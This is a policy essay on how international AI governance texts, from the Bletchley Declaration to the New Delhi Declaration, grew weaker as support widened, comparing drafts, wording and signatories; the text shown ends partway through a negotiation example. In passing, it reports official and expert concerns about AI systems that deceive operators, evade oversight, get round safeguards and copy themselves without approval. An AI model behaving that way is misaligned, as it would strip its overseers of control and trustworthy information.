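# How the search for broad agreement weakens AI governance goals, and what the weakened measures are worth

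## What is a diluted AI governance goal?

AI governance includes the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. International AI governance is recent. In November 2023, the UK government gathered 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (*Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023). Governments and AI companies have since signed a series of texts. Nearly all are soft law, meaning written norms that states or companies accept without taking on a legal duty.

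Dilution means weakening a goal or duty so that parties who would have objected will accept it. Many of the people who asked for AI governance texts wanted more than they got.

### One rule, six edits

Suppose a government starts from this draft:

> The government sets a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability that calls for approved safeguards. From 1 January, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must stop training and using that model until an independent evaluator has confirmed the safeguards. A developer that carries on loses its licence.

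Then the consultations begin, and the drafters make six changes, none of them absurd taken alone.

1. "Must stop" becomes "should aim to pause". The developer now owes an effort, and a company that tried and failed has kept its word.
2. Somebody adds "where appropriate". Nothing in the rule settles who judges that, so in practice the developer does.
3. "Training and using" shrinks to "releasing to the public". The company may finish the model and run it in-house.
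4. The date goes, and from then on no company can be late.
5. The independent evaluator goes too. The developer vouches for its own safeguards.
6. The drafters cut the sentence about the licence. (With no date, no evaluator and no clear duty, there is little left to punish anyway.)

The final version reads something like, "Where appropriate, a developer should aim to pause the public release of a model that crosses the risk threshold until it has confirmed the safeguards." A developer can sign that and change nothing. But the text still includes the threshold and the pause, so somebody who reads only the headline ("companies agree to pause dangerous models") could not tell the final version from the first.

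Of these edits, removing the outside evaluator probably weakens the goal most. If an evaluator publishes its results, journalists and legislators can use them to challenge a company even when the goal says only that it "should aim to pause." Without an evaluator, enforcing "must stop" depends on the company's own account of what its model can do.

Real texts contain the same devices. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces a text that nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November 2026. In it, developers undertake to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate" appears again a few words later. Drafters can also keep some strict elements and lose others. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that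 a White House task force agreed deadlines with AI developers in December 2026. Safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators were due by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees a month later. The agreement includes dates and outside evaluators, but nobody has explained what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

### What makes a measure strong

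The strength of a measure depends on how much it requires, how precisely it states those requirements, and who checks compliance. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) is the source of most of this definition. It proposed three dimensions for comparing international rules, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is how firmly a rule binds. The strongest form is an unconditional legal duty, followed by duties with escape clauses, wording that merely urges (the International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies), recommendations, and finally documents whose parties expressly state that they do not intend to be legally bound. Precision is how clearly a rule identifies the conduct it requires. At the lowest level, nobody can determine whether a party complies. Delegation is how far the parties hand interpretation, monitoring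 and enforcement to others, from courts at the top to a forum for talks at the bottom.

Most of the six edits fit these scales. "Should aim to" lowers obligation, "where appropriate" lowers both obligation and precision, and the missing date lowers precision. Removing the evaluator and the licence leaves almost no delegation. The narrower scope doesn't fit because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left the stringency of a rule's content out of their scheme. A binding, exact, court-enforced duty to put up a web page about safety would score high on all three scales and require almost nothing. The definition of strength therefore has to include "how much it requires" as a separate item.

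The dimensions also move independently. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, yet its parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. AI policy offers an odder combination. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 requirements worded with "must", and most of them sit outside binding law. A strong verb in a guideline is still a guideline. (For half of those jurisdictions, which have no binding AI instrument of their own, a guideline may be the strongest thing they have.)

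Vague wording is not always weak. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow people down more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if they were going to drive at 50 anyway. European competition law began with quite general prohibitions, which judges and officials turned into a rich body of rules. This was possible because there was a court to interpret them. States usually have no such court for their agreements with each other, so the parties that a vague rule governs also interpret it. In a statute with a regulator behind it, "as appropriate" lets the regulator decide what is appropriate, but in a summit text each signatory decides for itself.

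### Compromise, ambiguity and changed minds

A later draft that asks for less than an earlier one is evidence of weakening, but weakening can have legitimate causes. Legislators often trade demands, and Gutmann and Thompson defend the practice in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (2013). In a "classic compromise", as they call it, each side gives up something valuable to its opponents, and each still prefers the result to the status quo. One of their examples is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, in which liberals accepted lower rates on top incomes in return for ending loopholes that favoured the wealthy, and conservatives accepted the end of the loopholes in return for the lower rates. They contrast this with agreement on "common ground", where the parties set aside whatever divides them and adopt what they already share.

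Dilution weakens a strict proposal to reach common ground. The party with the strict demand gives something up, while the objector takes on nothing it would not have done anyway. An exchange is different. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US and China each supported the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. That was a modest trade, but neither government had to weaken its own text to get it.

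The objector does give its signature in return for a weaker text. That signature can bring a reluctant government into later meetings or joint testing, but it is worth much less when the government signs because the text requires nothing of it. Weakening a proposal doesn't always win more support either. Gutmann and Thompson quote the chairmen of a US commission on public debt, who found that "the tougher our proposal, the more people came aboard", since members would accept painful cuts only if they saw others accept them too.

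Deliberate ambiguity is harder to tell apart from dilution, because diplomats use it to defend vague texts. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who cannot settle a deep disagreement but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do and leave open why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. The paper applies this to scholars concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks, but the idea also applies to governments. Two ministers can both back a duty to report serious AI incidents within three days, one because she fears runaway systems and the other because he wants to protect consumers. They agree on an exact duty without agreeing on the reasons for it, whereas a diluted text usually gives reasons everyone can accept and leaves the duty vague.

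A goal is not diluted when its drafters weaken it because they have changed their minds, as when a government drops a testing requirement because the tests caught nothing. If the drafters would restore the old wording once the objectors left the room, the goal was diluted. Changes of mind can also make people more cautious. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British policy moved from a light touch and a focus on bias in the late 2010s to a focus on catastrophic risk after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. LaCasse reports that in December 2026 Bill Gates told Congress that he had always wanted technology to go as fast as possible, but "with AI, my feelings are different".

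Finally, a text can be weak without having been weakened. On 4 December 2026, a group of AI developers endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that came out of a meeting King Charles III had convened in Scotland. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim was never to prescribe a regulatory system, so the absence of enforceable duties is hardly evidence that anyone's draft was weakened. But the participants worked out the text in confidential discussions, and the king himself spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", so somebody may have asked for more. Drafters may also leave out what they expect others to refuse, which is a form of dilution that comparing drafts cannot reveal. Claims of dilution are claims about motive, and they are best supported when earlier drafts are public or a participant has described the discussions.

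### Who objects, and to what

A camp is a group of governments, companies or advocates that agree on what AI policy should mainly do. Four camps matter most, and each has serious arguments for its view.

Those who fear catastrophe or loss of control start from the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI whose goals differ from ours could deceive its operators, escape containment and pursue its goals without human control. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs this argument from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and takes the standard objection, that such claims cannot be tested, from the investor Marc Andreessen. The camp's reply is partly about timing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that by the time the uncertainties are resolved, governments may no longer have the time or goodwill to set up controls. This is no longer a fringe position. In late 2026 the British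 prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could escape human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The camp wants thresholds, outside testing and the power to stop, which is roughly what the strict rule above requires.

People concerned with present harms see the urgent problems as those that already have victims, such as biased decisions, opaque systems, surveillance and disinformation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes civil society groups that document these harms as they accumulate. Existing courts and agencies can often act on them. A stop rule that applies only above some future capability would do nothing about a hiring tool in use today. This camp also tends to suspect that voluntary pledges serve the industry. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical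 of the industry's power, dismissed the New Delhi summit text of February 2026 as "another round of generic voluntary promises", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

The growth and national-advantage camp thinks the rules are the larger danger. It argues that delay would mean lost lives and income if AI speeds up medicine and science, that compliance costs push developers towards laxer countries, and that a rival who doesn't stop gets the technology first. US Vice President JD Vance argued against Europe's tough approach at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This camp objects to "must stop", and even more to any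 foreign or international body deciding when to stop.

Access and development come first for many poorer countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African governments' speeches and national strategies, describes a continent that largely consumes frontier systems and doesn't produce them. Kerry and colleagues observe that for many such governments, AI governance is one part of a larger agenda of using AI for development. These governments have reason to ask who sets the threshold, and whether a rule written by the few countries that build frontier models will also keep other countries from getting them. Asking this doesn't mean they are indifferent to safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries.

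The camps overlap, and a single ministry can belong to two of them, sometimes taking both positions in one speech. Stix and Maas call the division between near-term and long-term concerns a "fuzzy split", and they point out that effects such as surveillance and job automation may grow as AI systems improve. Ritchie and colleagues describe a British government that pursues growth and risk reduction at once.

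People who praise a text for its broad support often confuse two properties, acceptability and robustness. A measure is acceptable to the degree that camps do not object to it, and robust to the degree that it is useful across the different ways AI may develop. Each of the six edits made the stop rule more acceptable, but it is hard to think of a future in which they also made it more useful.

### Soft law, safety institutes and the texts since 2023

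Scholars often use "soft law" to cover more than non-binding texts. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) treat law as softer whenever obligation, precision or delegation is weaker, so a binding treaty that mostly commits states to "endeavour" to act would count. They also argue that states often prefer softer arrangements for good reasons. In AI policy, soft law has supplied wording for binding law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's binding AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not binding. Binding international law on AI also exists, chiefly the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, but the summits and company pledges have produced none.

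They did produce some institutions, or at least helped to. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain announced the first one a week before Bletchley, and the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the EU followed. These bodies are the natural candidates for the outside evaluator in a stop rule, although being able to test models does not give them the power to stop anyone. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names, though this does not in itself weaken their duties. Signatories of the Paris Declaration likewise refer to the institutes' joint network as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

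The main texts since 2023 are these. Two of them bear the name of Paris, and they are separate documents with different signatories.

| Date | Text | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary AI commitments to the White House | Companies |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Governments |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies |
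| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | Governments and organisations |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments and organisations |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Companies, with the White House |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Governments and companies |
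| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Companies |

The next summit in the series takes place in Geneva in 2027. Burnham also wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 meeting in Manchester that November.

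## What did the summit declarations say, from Bletchley to New Delhi?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four AI summits and signed five main texts. Two come from Seoul, where leaders signed a declaration and ministers signed a longer statement the next day. All five are short and public, so the simplest way to see what changed is to compare the official versions.

The word counts below cover each text's body and subheadings, but not its title or list of signatories. Counts of "risk" include "risks" and "risk-based".

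| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Signatories | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 90 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund |
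| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; possible "catastrophic" harm | None in particular | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Damage to information integrity | None |
| Duties of developers | Strong responsibility for safety; encouragement to be open about plans | "Particular responsibility" | Particular responsibility; encouragement to assess and reduce harm | None | None |
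| Dated next step | Meet again in 2024 | Meet again in France | Proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit | A list of 2025 conferences | None |
| Main verbs | affirm, resolve, welcome | recognise, support, call for | recognise, acknowledge, plan | recognise, commend, note | recognise, take note |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, reports a similar count, with 15 references to safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. These totals are higher than the table's, perhaps because they include titles. The larger difference is that the paper counts the Seoul leaders' declaration but not the ministers' statement, which makes the decline look steady. With the ministers' statement included,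 "safety" becomes more common in 2024 and then nearly disappears in 2025.

Word counts are a crude measure, though, because the Seoul ministers' statement is about 50% longer than the Bletchley Declaration. Per page, "safety" appears about as often in both, and "risk" appears slightly less often in the Seoul statement. The topics the ministers covered are a better reason to call Seoul stronger.

### Bletchley: catastrophic harm, and action "as appropriate"

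In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said the harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system pursues something other than what its makers wanted. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology because, they said, nobody fully understands what these models can do.

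That is plain language for a document that the United States, China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all accepted. The part about action is much more careful. The signatories "resolve" to work together, to cooperate more closely on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research, and to keep up a global dialogue. The purpose of the cooperation on frontier risks is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Because "as appropriate" qualifies only "act", governments promised without reservation to study the risks, but each kept the right to decide whether to do anything about them.

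The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in the Bletchley Declaration, which is about two pages long. The signatories also planned to build "respective" policies and recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. A government could have claimed to be following the declaration whether it passed a strict licensing law or no law at all.

The Bletchley Declaration also places few firm requirements on developers. It states that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The signatories encourage these companies to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. But the declaration sets no deadline for publishing the plans, no minimum content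 for them and no body to review them. Its only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

The declaration has something for each of the four camps. People who fear catastrophe get a sentence about catastrophic harm, and people concerned with present harms get a list that includes fairness, bias, privacy and accountability. The growth camp gets a line asking countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and poorer countries get passages on the digital divide and capacity building. These passages don't contradict one another, mainly because they require little.

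Singh and colleagues point out that countries and companies at the 2023 Bletchley summit also agreed that states would test next-generation models before deployment, partly through the new AI safety institutes. This was the summit's most concrete result, but it was left out of the declaration, the text with the broadest support. It appears instead in a separate chair's statement, which the leaders in Seoul later acknowledged.

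### Seoul: two texts in two days

The leaders' text from Seoul is the vaguer one. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the summit's government documents. In the declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU refer to "the broad range of risks from AI" without describing any. They present safety as one of three linked goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. They also "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at the same summit.

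The leaders attached an annex on scientific cooperation, which is more definite. Even there, they wrote only that the steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and writing evaluations jointly.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement, in which they recognised that AI models could pose two kinds of "severe risks".

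The first is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model able or inclined to escape human oversight. The ministers said this might happen if a model got round safeguards, manipulated and deceived people, or copied and adapted itself without human approval. The Bletchley declaration had described the same worry as "issues of control", while the Seoul wording describes behaviour an evaluator could test for.

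The ministers then set out plans to work with companies, civil society and academics to define which capabilities could pose severe risks, and to identify the thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". That wording means judging a model as it would be without its protections. A model that would guide an amateur through making a pathogen if its filters were removed would be over such a threshold, even if the version on sale refuses every such request. Whether the filters are good enough is a later question. The ministers' list of things to consider in assessing the risks includes a model's capabilities, its tendencies, its likely misuses, how many people it reaches and how well its safeguards hold up against deliberate attacks.

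They also aimed to develop proposals "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France", which was less than nine months away. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the leaders' declaration sets a similar target date.

The statement still has large gaps. The ministers planned to set thresholds without agreeing on what anyone would have to do if a model crossed one. They recognised a role for governments in managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. They also recognised an "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluation, but did not require it.

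The Seoul ministers' statement uses weaker verbs for safety than for its other goals. "We are committed" occurs four times, for an environment that helps innovation, wider access to AI resources, AI education, and using AI on the world's great problems. The phrase doesn't occur in the part on safety, where the ministers recognise, acknowledge, encourage, affirm and plan. On the three scales of obligation, precision and delegation, Seoul was considerably more precise than Bletchley but added almost no obligation. It delegated a little more, through the safety institutes, which were to share evaluation data and write testing guidelines together.

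In Seoul in 2024, ten leaders signed a general declaration and 27 ministers signed a more specific statement. This is probably because leaders' declarations tend to set a tone and leave detail to ministers, so it doesn't show that larger groups agree on stronger texts. The ministers' statement does show that 27 governments, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the US, could agree to a description of AI systems deceiving their operators. Singh and colleagues list India as a notable absentee from Seoul, but it was absent only from the leaders' declaration.

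Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed the statement without having been at Bletchley, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration later, in October 2024. China's absence matters most for frontier AI. It fits the idea that precise wording makes countries less likely to sign, although a single absence could have many explanations.

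### What became of the thresholds

On the day the Seoul summit ended, British officials titled their press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on severe AI risks, and they listed thresholds first. But the ministers had written that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". This wording is weaker than a commitment because it leaves the ministers free to change the plan, produce no proposals, or drop any proposals after considering them.

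The summit in France opened on 10 February 2025. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and does not mention the plan to write some. It also does not use the words "frontier" or "severe". The only risk the signatories undertook to address was AI's risk to "information integrity", roughly the danger that false or manipulated content crowds out reliable information.

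The Paris statement covers Bletchley and Seoul in a short passage. The signatories "commend" the two summits for helping international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic usage, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists, so a government can note a document it dislikes. The statement uses "safety" four times, and two of those uses are in this passage about earlier meetings.

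Turnover among the signatories does not easily explain the change. Of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 signed the Paris statement. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US, and the last two openly refused. So most of the governments that had planned proposals on thresholds signed a text that left out the plan. They did not strictly break a promise, since a government that held one workshop on thresholds in the autumn of 2024 could fairly claim to have pursued the ambition.

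The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the Paris text as it stood on 7 February, three days before the summit. This draft is almost identical to the final version and also has no thresholds, so they were either removed before then or never included. Only one sentence changed substantially. The draft said that participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the final version they only take note of efforts and discussions in forums that examine AI governance. This small edit weakens the text because the signatories no longer claim to have done any of the work themselves. A footnote in the draft also limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

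The Paris signatories also described a new platform to support AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They listed human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property among the matters for global reflection. Campaigners concerned with AI's present harms might well prefer this text to the Seoul one. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel on AI. The panel now exists, and the UN planned its first global forum on AI for July 2026. But the commitment came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted in 2024, so the Paris summit deserves only a little of the credit.

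The idea of thresholds survived among scientists. The ministers in Seoul had also resolved to support further expert reports on AI risk, and this part of their plan held up better. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the UK released a new International AI Safety Report shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the expert panel, presented it there. The report discusses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. The governments' declaration at the summit did not mention thresholds.

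### New Delhi: no "safety", no "risk"

A word count of the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), confirms that it uses neither word. It also omits "safe", "harm", "frontier" and "oversight". "Voluntary" appears ten times, and the endorsers "take note" of something six times.

The New Delhi declaration has seven parts for the summit's seven themes, among them access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The part closest to the summits' original subject, safety, is two paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In one of them the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The section does not specify what developers should do, by when, or who would check.

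A phrase in this paragraph closely resembles one from Bletchley. In 2023, governments called it "especially urgent" to better understand the potential risks and the actions that could address them. In 2026, they were "noting that deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The 2026 wording refers to security aspects instead of risks, omits the actions to address them, and calls the matter important rather than especially urgent. Whether or not the drafters had the older text in front of them, the two versions show how much the shared position shrank in 27 months, while the models became far more capable.

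Safety still mattered to some people in New Delhi. Brookings argues that it "still played a part", and cites the line in which endorsers call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Nidhi Singh and Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, set out to rebut the view that India had left frontier risks behind. There is some truth in this. Security covers much of what people mean by misuse, and a system that deceived its operators would hardly count as trustworthy. But those adjectives can be read generously to include most of the Seoul risks or narrowly to include none, and nothing in the text settles which reading is right.

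Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed separate voluntary commitments at the summit. Singh and colleagues describe two of these commitments, neither of which deals with severe risks. One is to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, and the other is to improve testing across languages and cultures.

The declaration is also weak on the goals that India had put first, such as wider access to computing power, data and models. The main instrument for access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the endorsers "take note of" as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". By Singh and colleagues' count, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, against 92 endorsers of the declaration, so more than two thirds of those who noted the charter did not sign up to it. The "take note" wording let endorsers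 accept the declaration without supporting every initiative. The EU reportedly did this, withholding support from some initiatives because it thought they duplicated work at the UN, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a report by an advisory firm.

Press and policy summaries described the New Delhi declaration more favourably than its wording justifies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described an agreement built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development". Singh and colleagues wrote that the declaration centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". Of these adjectives, only "voluntary" appears in the declaration.

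### The drafts, and the commons that lost its name

Drafts are the best place to look for dilution, but a late draft of the New Delhi declaration is almost identical to the final version. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces the draft, which Council staff sent to a working party of member states on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. Later edits corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "to fostering" to "to foster", removed a placeholder for the number of countries, and replaced a dummy list (A, B, C) with the real endorsers. The paragraphs on secure and trusted AI are the same word for word, and "safety" and "risk" were already missing.

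Three days later the Council of the European Union sent out the declaration again as the text that the European Commission was to endorse for the EU. The wording had therefore largely settled a week before ministers and heads of government arrived. Free Malaysia Today reports that India's government delayed the release by a day to maximise the number of signatories. The delay seems to have added signatories without changing the wording.

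The comparison doesn't rule out that the drafters weakened the text, because the 10 February document is labelled "revised". There was an earlier version, and any real bargaining over the safety language must have happened before that date.

In December 2025, India's Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that the working group on safe and trusted AI would meet to discuss ways "to establish an AI Safety Commons for the Global South", a shared stock of tools and methods for testing AI systems. In the February draft and the final text, it is called the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group reports that the name changed during the negotiations, and that the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit, also did not make it into the declaration. The official documents support the report of a renaming and show that it happened between 10 December and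 10 February. The working group's title, "Safe and Trusted AI", similarly became the heading "Secure and Trusted AI".

It is less clear how much the renaming matters. The function looks much the same, at least on paper. Singh and colleagues describe the proposed Safety Commons as a global repository for the testing, evaluation and deployment of AI systems in the Global South. The endorsers of the declaration recognised a platform of "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" that everybody can use and adapt. A tester who needs a benchmark could use the platform under either name. But the name could affect which tests the platform includes. The word "safety" would give its managers a reason to add tests for dangerous capabilities, while a "trusted" repository could fill up with tests of accuracy and translation. The platform had not yet launched to the public when DGA Group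 wrote its report at the end of February 2026, so nobody could check which kind of tests it would contain.

### The longest list of signatories

The New Delhi Declaration has the broadest support of any text in the series. Fortune reported 88 endorsers at the close and DGA Group reported 89. The official list has since grown to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues' table has 92 countries plus the two organisations, which seems to count the organisations twice. Endorsers include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States.

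It also includes 25 of the 27 countries whose ministers signed the Seoul statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. In May 2024, these 25 governments signed a statement describing AI systems that deceive people and copy themselves without permission. In February 2026, they endorsed a text that mentions no risks from AI. Some of them had changed their view of the subject in between, and others presumably had not, but we can't tell which from a declaration that all of them could accept.

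Across the five texts, those with more support tended to have weaker content, though only roughly. The three texts supported by 10 to 28 countries include both the strongest (the ministers' statement) and one of the vaguest (the leaders' declaration). The two texts supported by more than 50 countries are the only ones without duties for developers. Five documents are too few to prove a rule, and the later summits differed from the earlier ones in host, purpose and political moment as well as size.

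No later summit has produced a declaration. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), the next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the UN telecommunications agency's annual conference on AI. DGA Group expects the United Arab Emirates to host the one after that. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is not part of this series.

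Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss government outlined its plans for the summit in August 2026. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second would bring back a word that was missing in New Delhi, but would apply it to the use of AI, whereas the signatories at Bletchley and Seoul were also concerned with how companies design and develop it. The Swiss minister Albert Rosti told an audience in Geneva that his country wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. He did not mention thresholds in the parts of the speech that NDTV reported.

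## Why did the summit texts get weaker?

The simplest explanation is that the drafters asked for less to get more signatures. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this pattern in a 1980 book about managing fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, and called it the "law of the least ambitious program". It holds that countries that can act only by agreement will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts.

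*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists the law's assumptions, which are that governments decide by consensus, judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it, and care only about their own gains. Underdal added that the measure must need the agreement of all significant parties, and that they must consider it "only on its own merits", not accept it in return for something else. He allowed that arguments, payments or pressure can move a reluctant government, but thought that international bargaining usually favours those who oppose new collective action.

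The need to satisfy the least enthusiastic member could explain why a text is weak, but not why the next one is weaker. If that member never changed, the texts should be equally weak. The summit texts shrank between 2024 and 2026, so something must have changed. Perhaps the most reluctant government became more reluctant, a more reluctant one joined, or the drafters stopped asking for as much.

### Who can block a summit text?

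Hovi and Sprinz accept that the law fits many cases but argue that it covers fewer than scholars often claim. Much depends on the decision rule. In a large database of environmental agreements, consensus or unanimity made up 79% of the decision rules that countries used in practice. The UN General Assembly and the EU's Council of Ministers, however, decide many things by majority, so the least enthusiastic member can be outvoted.

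Nobody votes on an AI summit declaration, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign. When the US and the UK refused the Paris statement in February 2025, France published it anyway with 58 countries behind it. So no government has a formal veto over a summit text. Underdal narrowed his own claim in 1998, when he wrote that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect after the US had repudiated it. At an AI summit, the host largely decides who is pivotal. If it thinks the declaration is not worth having without a certain government, that government can have any passage removed. A host that wants as many signatures as possible gives every government some of that power.

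The outcome also depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Underdal assumed that each country then goes its own way. But many organisations have rules that stay in force until the members agree to drop them, so the advantage shifts to members who want to keep the rules. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could keep them there by vetoing their removal.

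The AI summits don't produce rules that stay in force until someone repeals them. In Seoul, 27 ministers planned to work out proposals for risk thresholds. France left the plan out of the next declaration and it lapsed, and the governments that supported it had no formal chance to object. Each host drafted its declaration from scratch, which is probably a large part of why the texts could get weaker.

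Whether the summit texts became less ambitious also depends on how ambition is measured. Hovi and Sprinz count a programme as more ambitious if it has more parties, covers more issues, sets stricter rules or gives more authority to an international body, and they acknowledge that a programme can be more ambitious in one of these respects and less in another. The New Delhi Declaration, with 90 countries and seven themes, has more parties than the Seoul ministers' statement and possibly covers more issues, but its requirements and provisions for checking compliance are weaker. Someone who cares mainly about spreading the benefits of AI could deny that the series became less ambitious.

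### Five parties and one rule

An invented example helps show when weakening a text to gain a signature is worthwhile. Suppose five parties are negotiating a single rule on frontier AI, with its strength scored from 0 to 10. Each party accepts any rule up to its own limit and stays out if the rule is stronger. Party A has a limit of 2 and does 50% of the world's frontier development. The limits and shares of the other parties are 3 and 20% for B, 5 and 15% for C, 7 and 10% for D, and 9 and 5% for E.

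As a crude measure of what the rule achieves, multiply its strength by the share of frontier development that it covers.

| Strength of the rule | Who accepts it | Share covered | Strength × share | The same, if strengths below 3 achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
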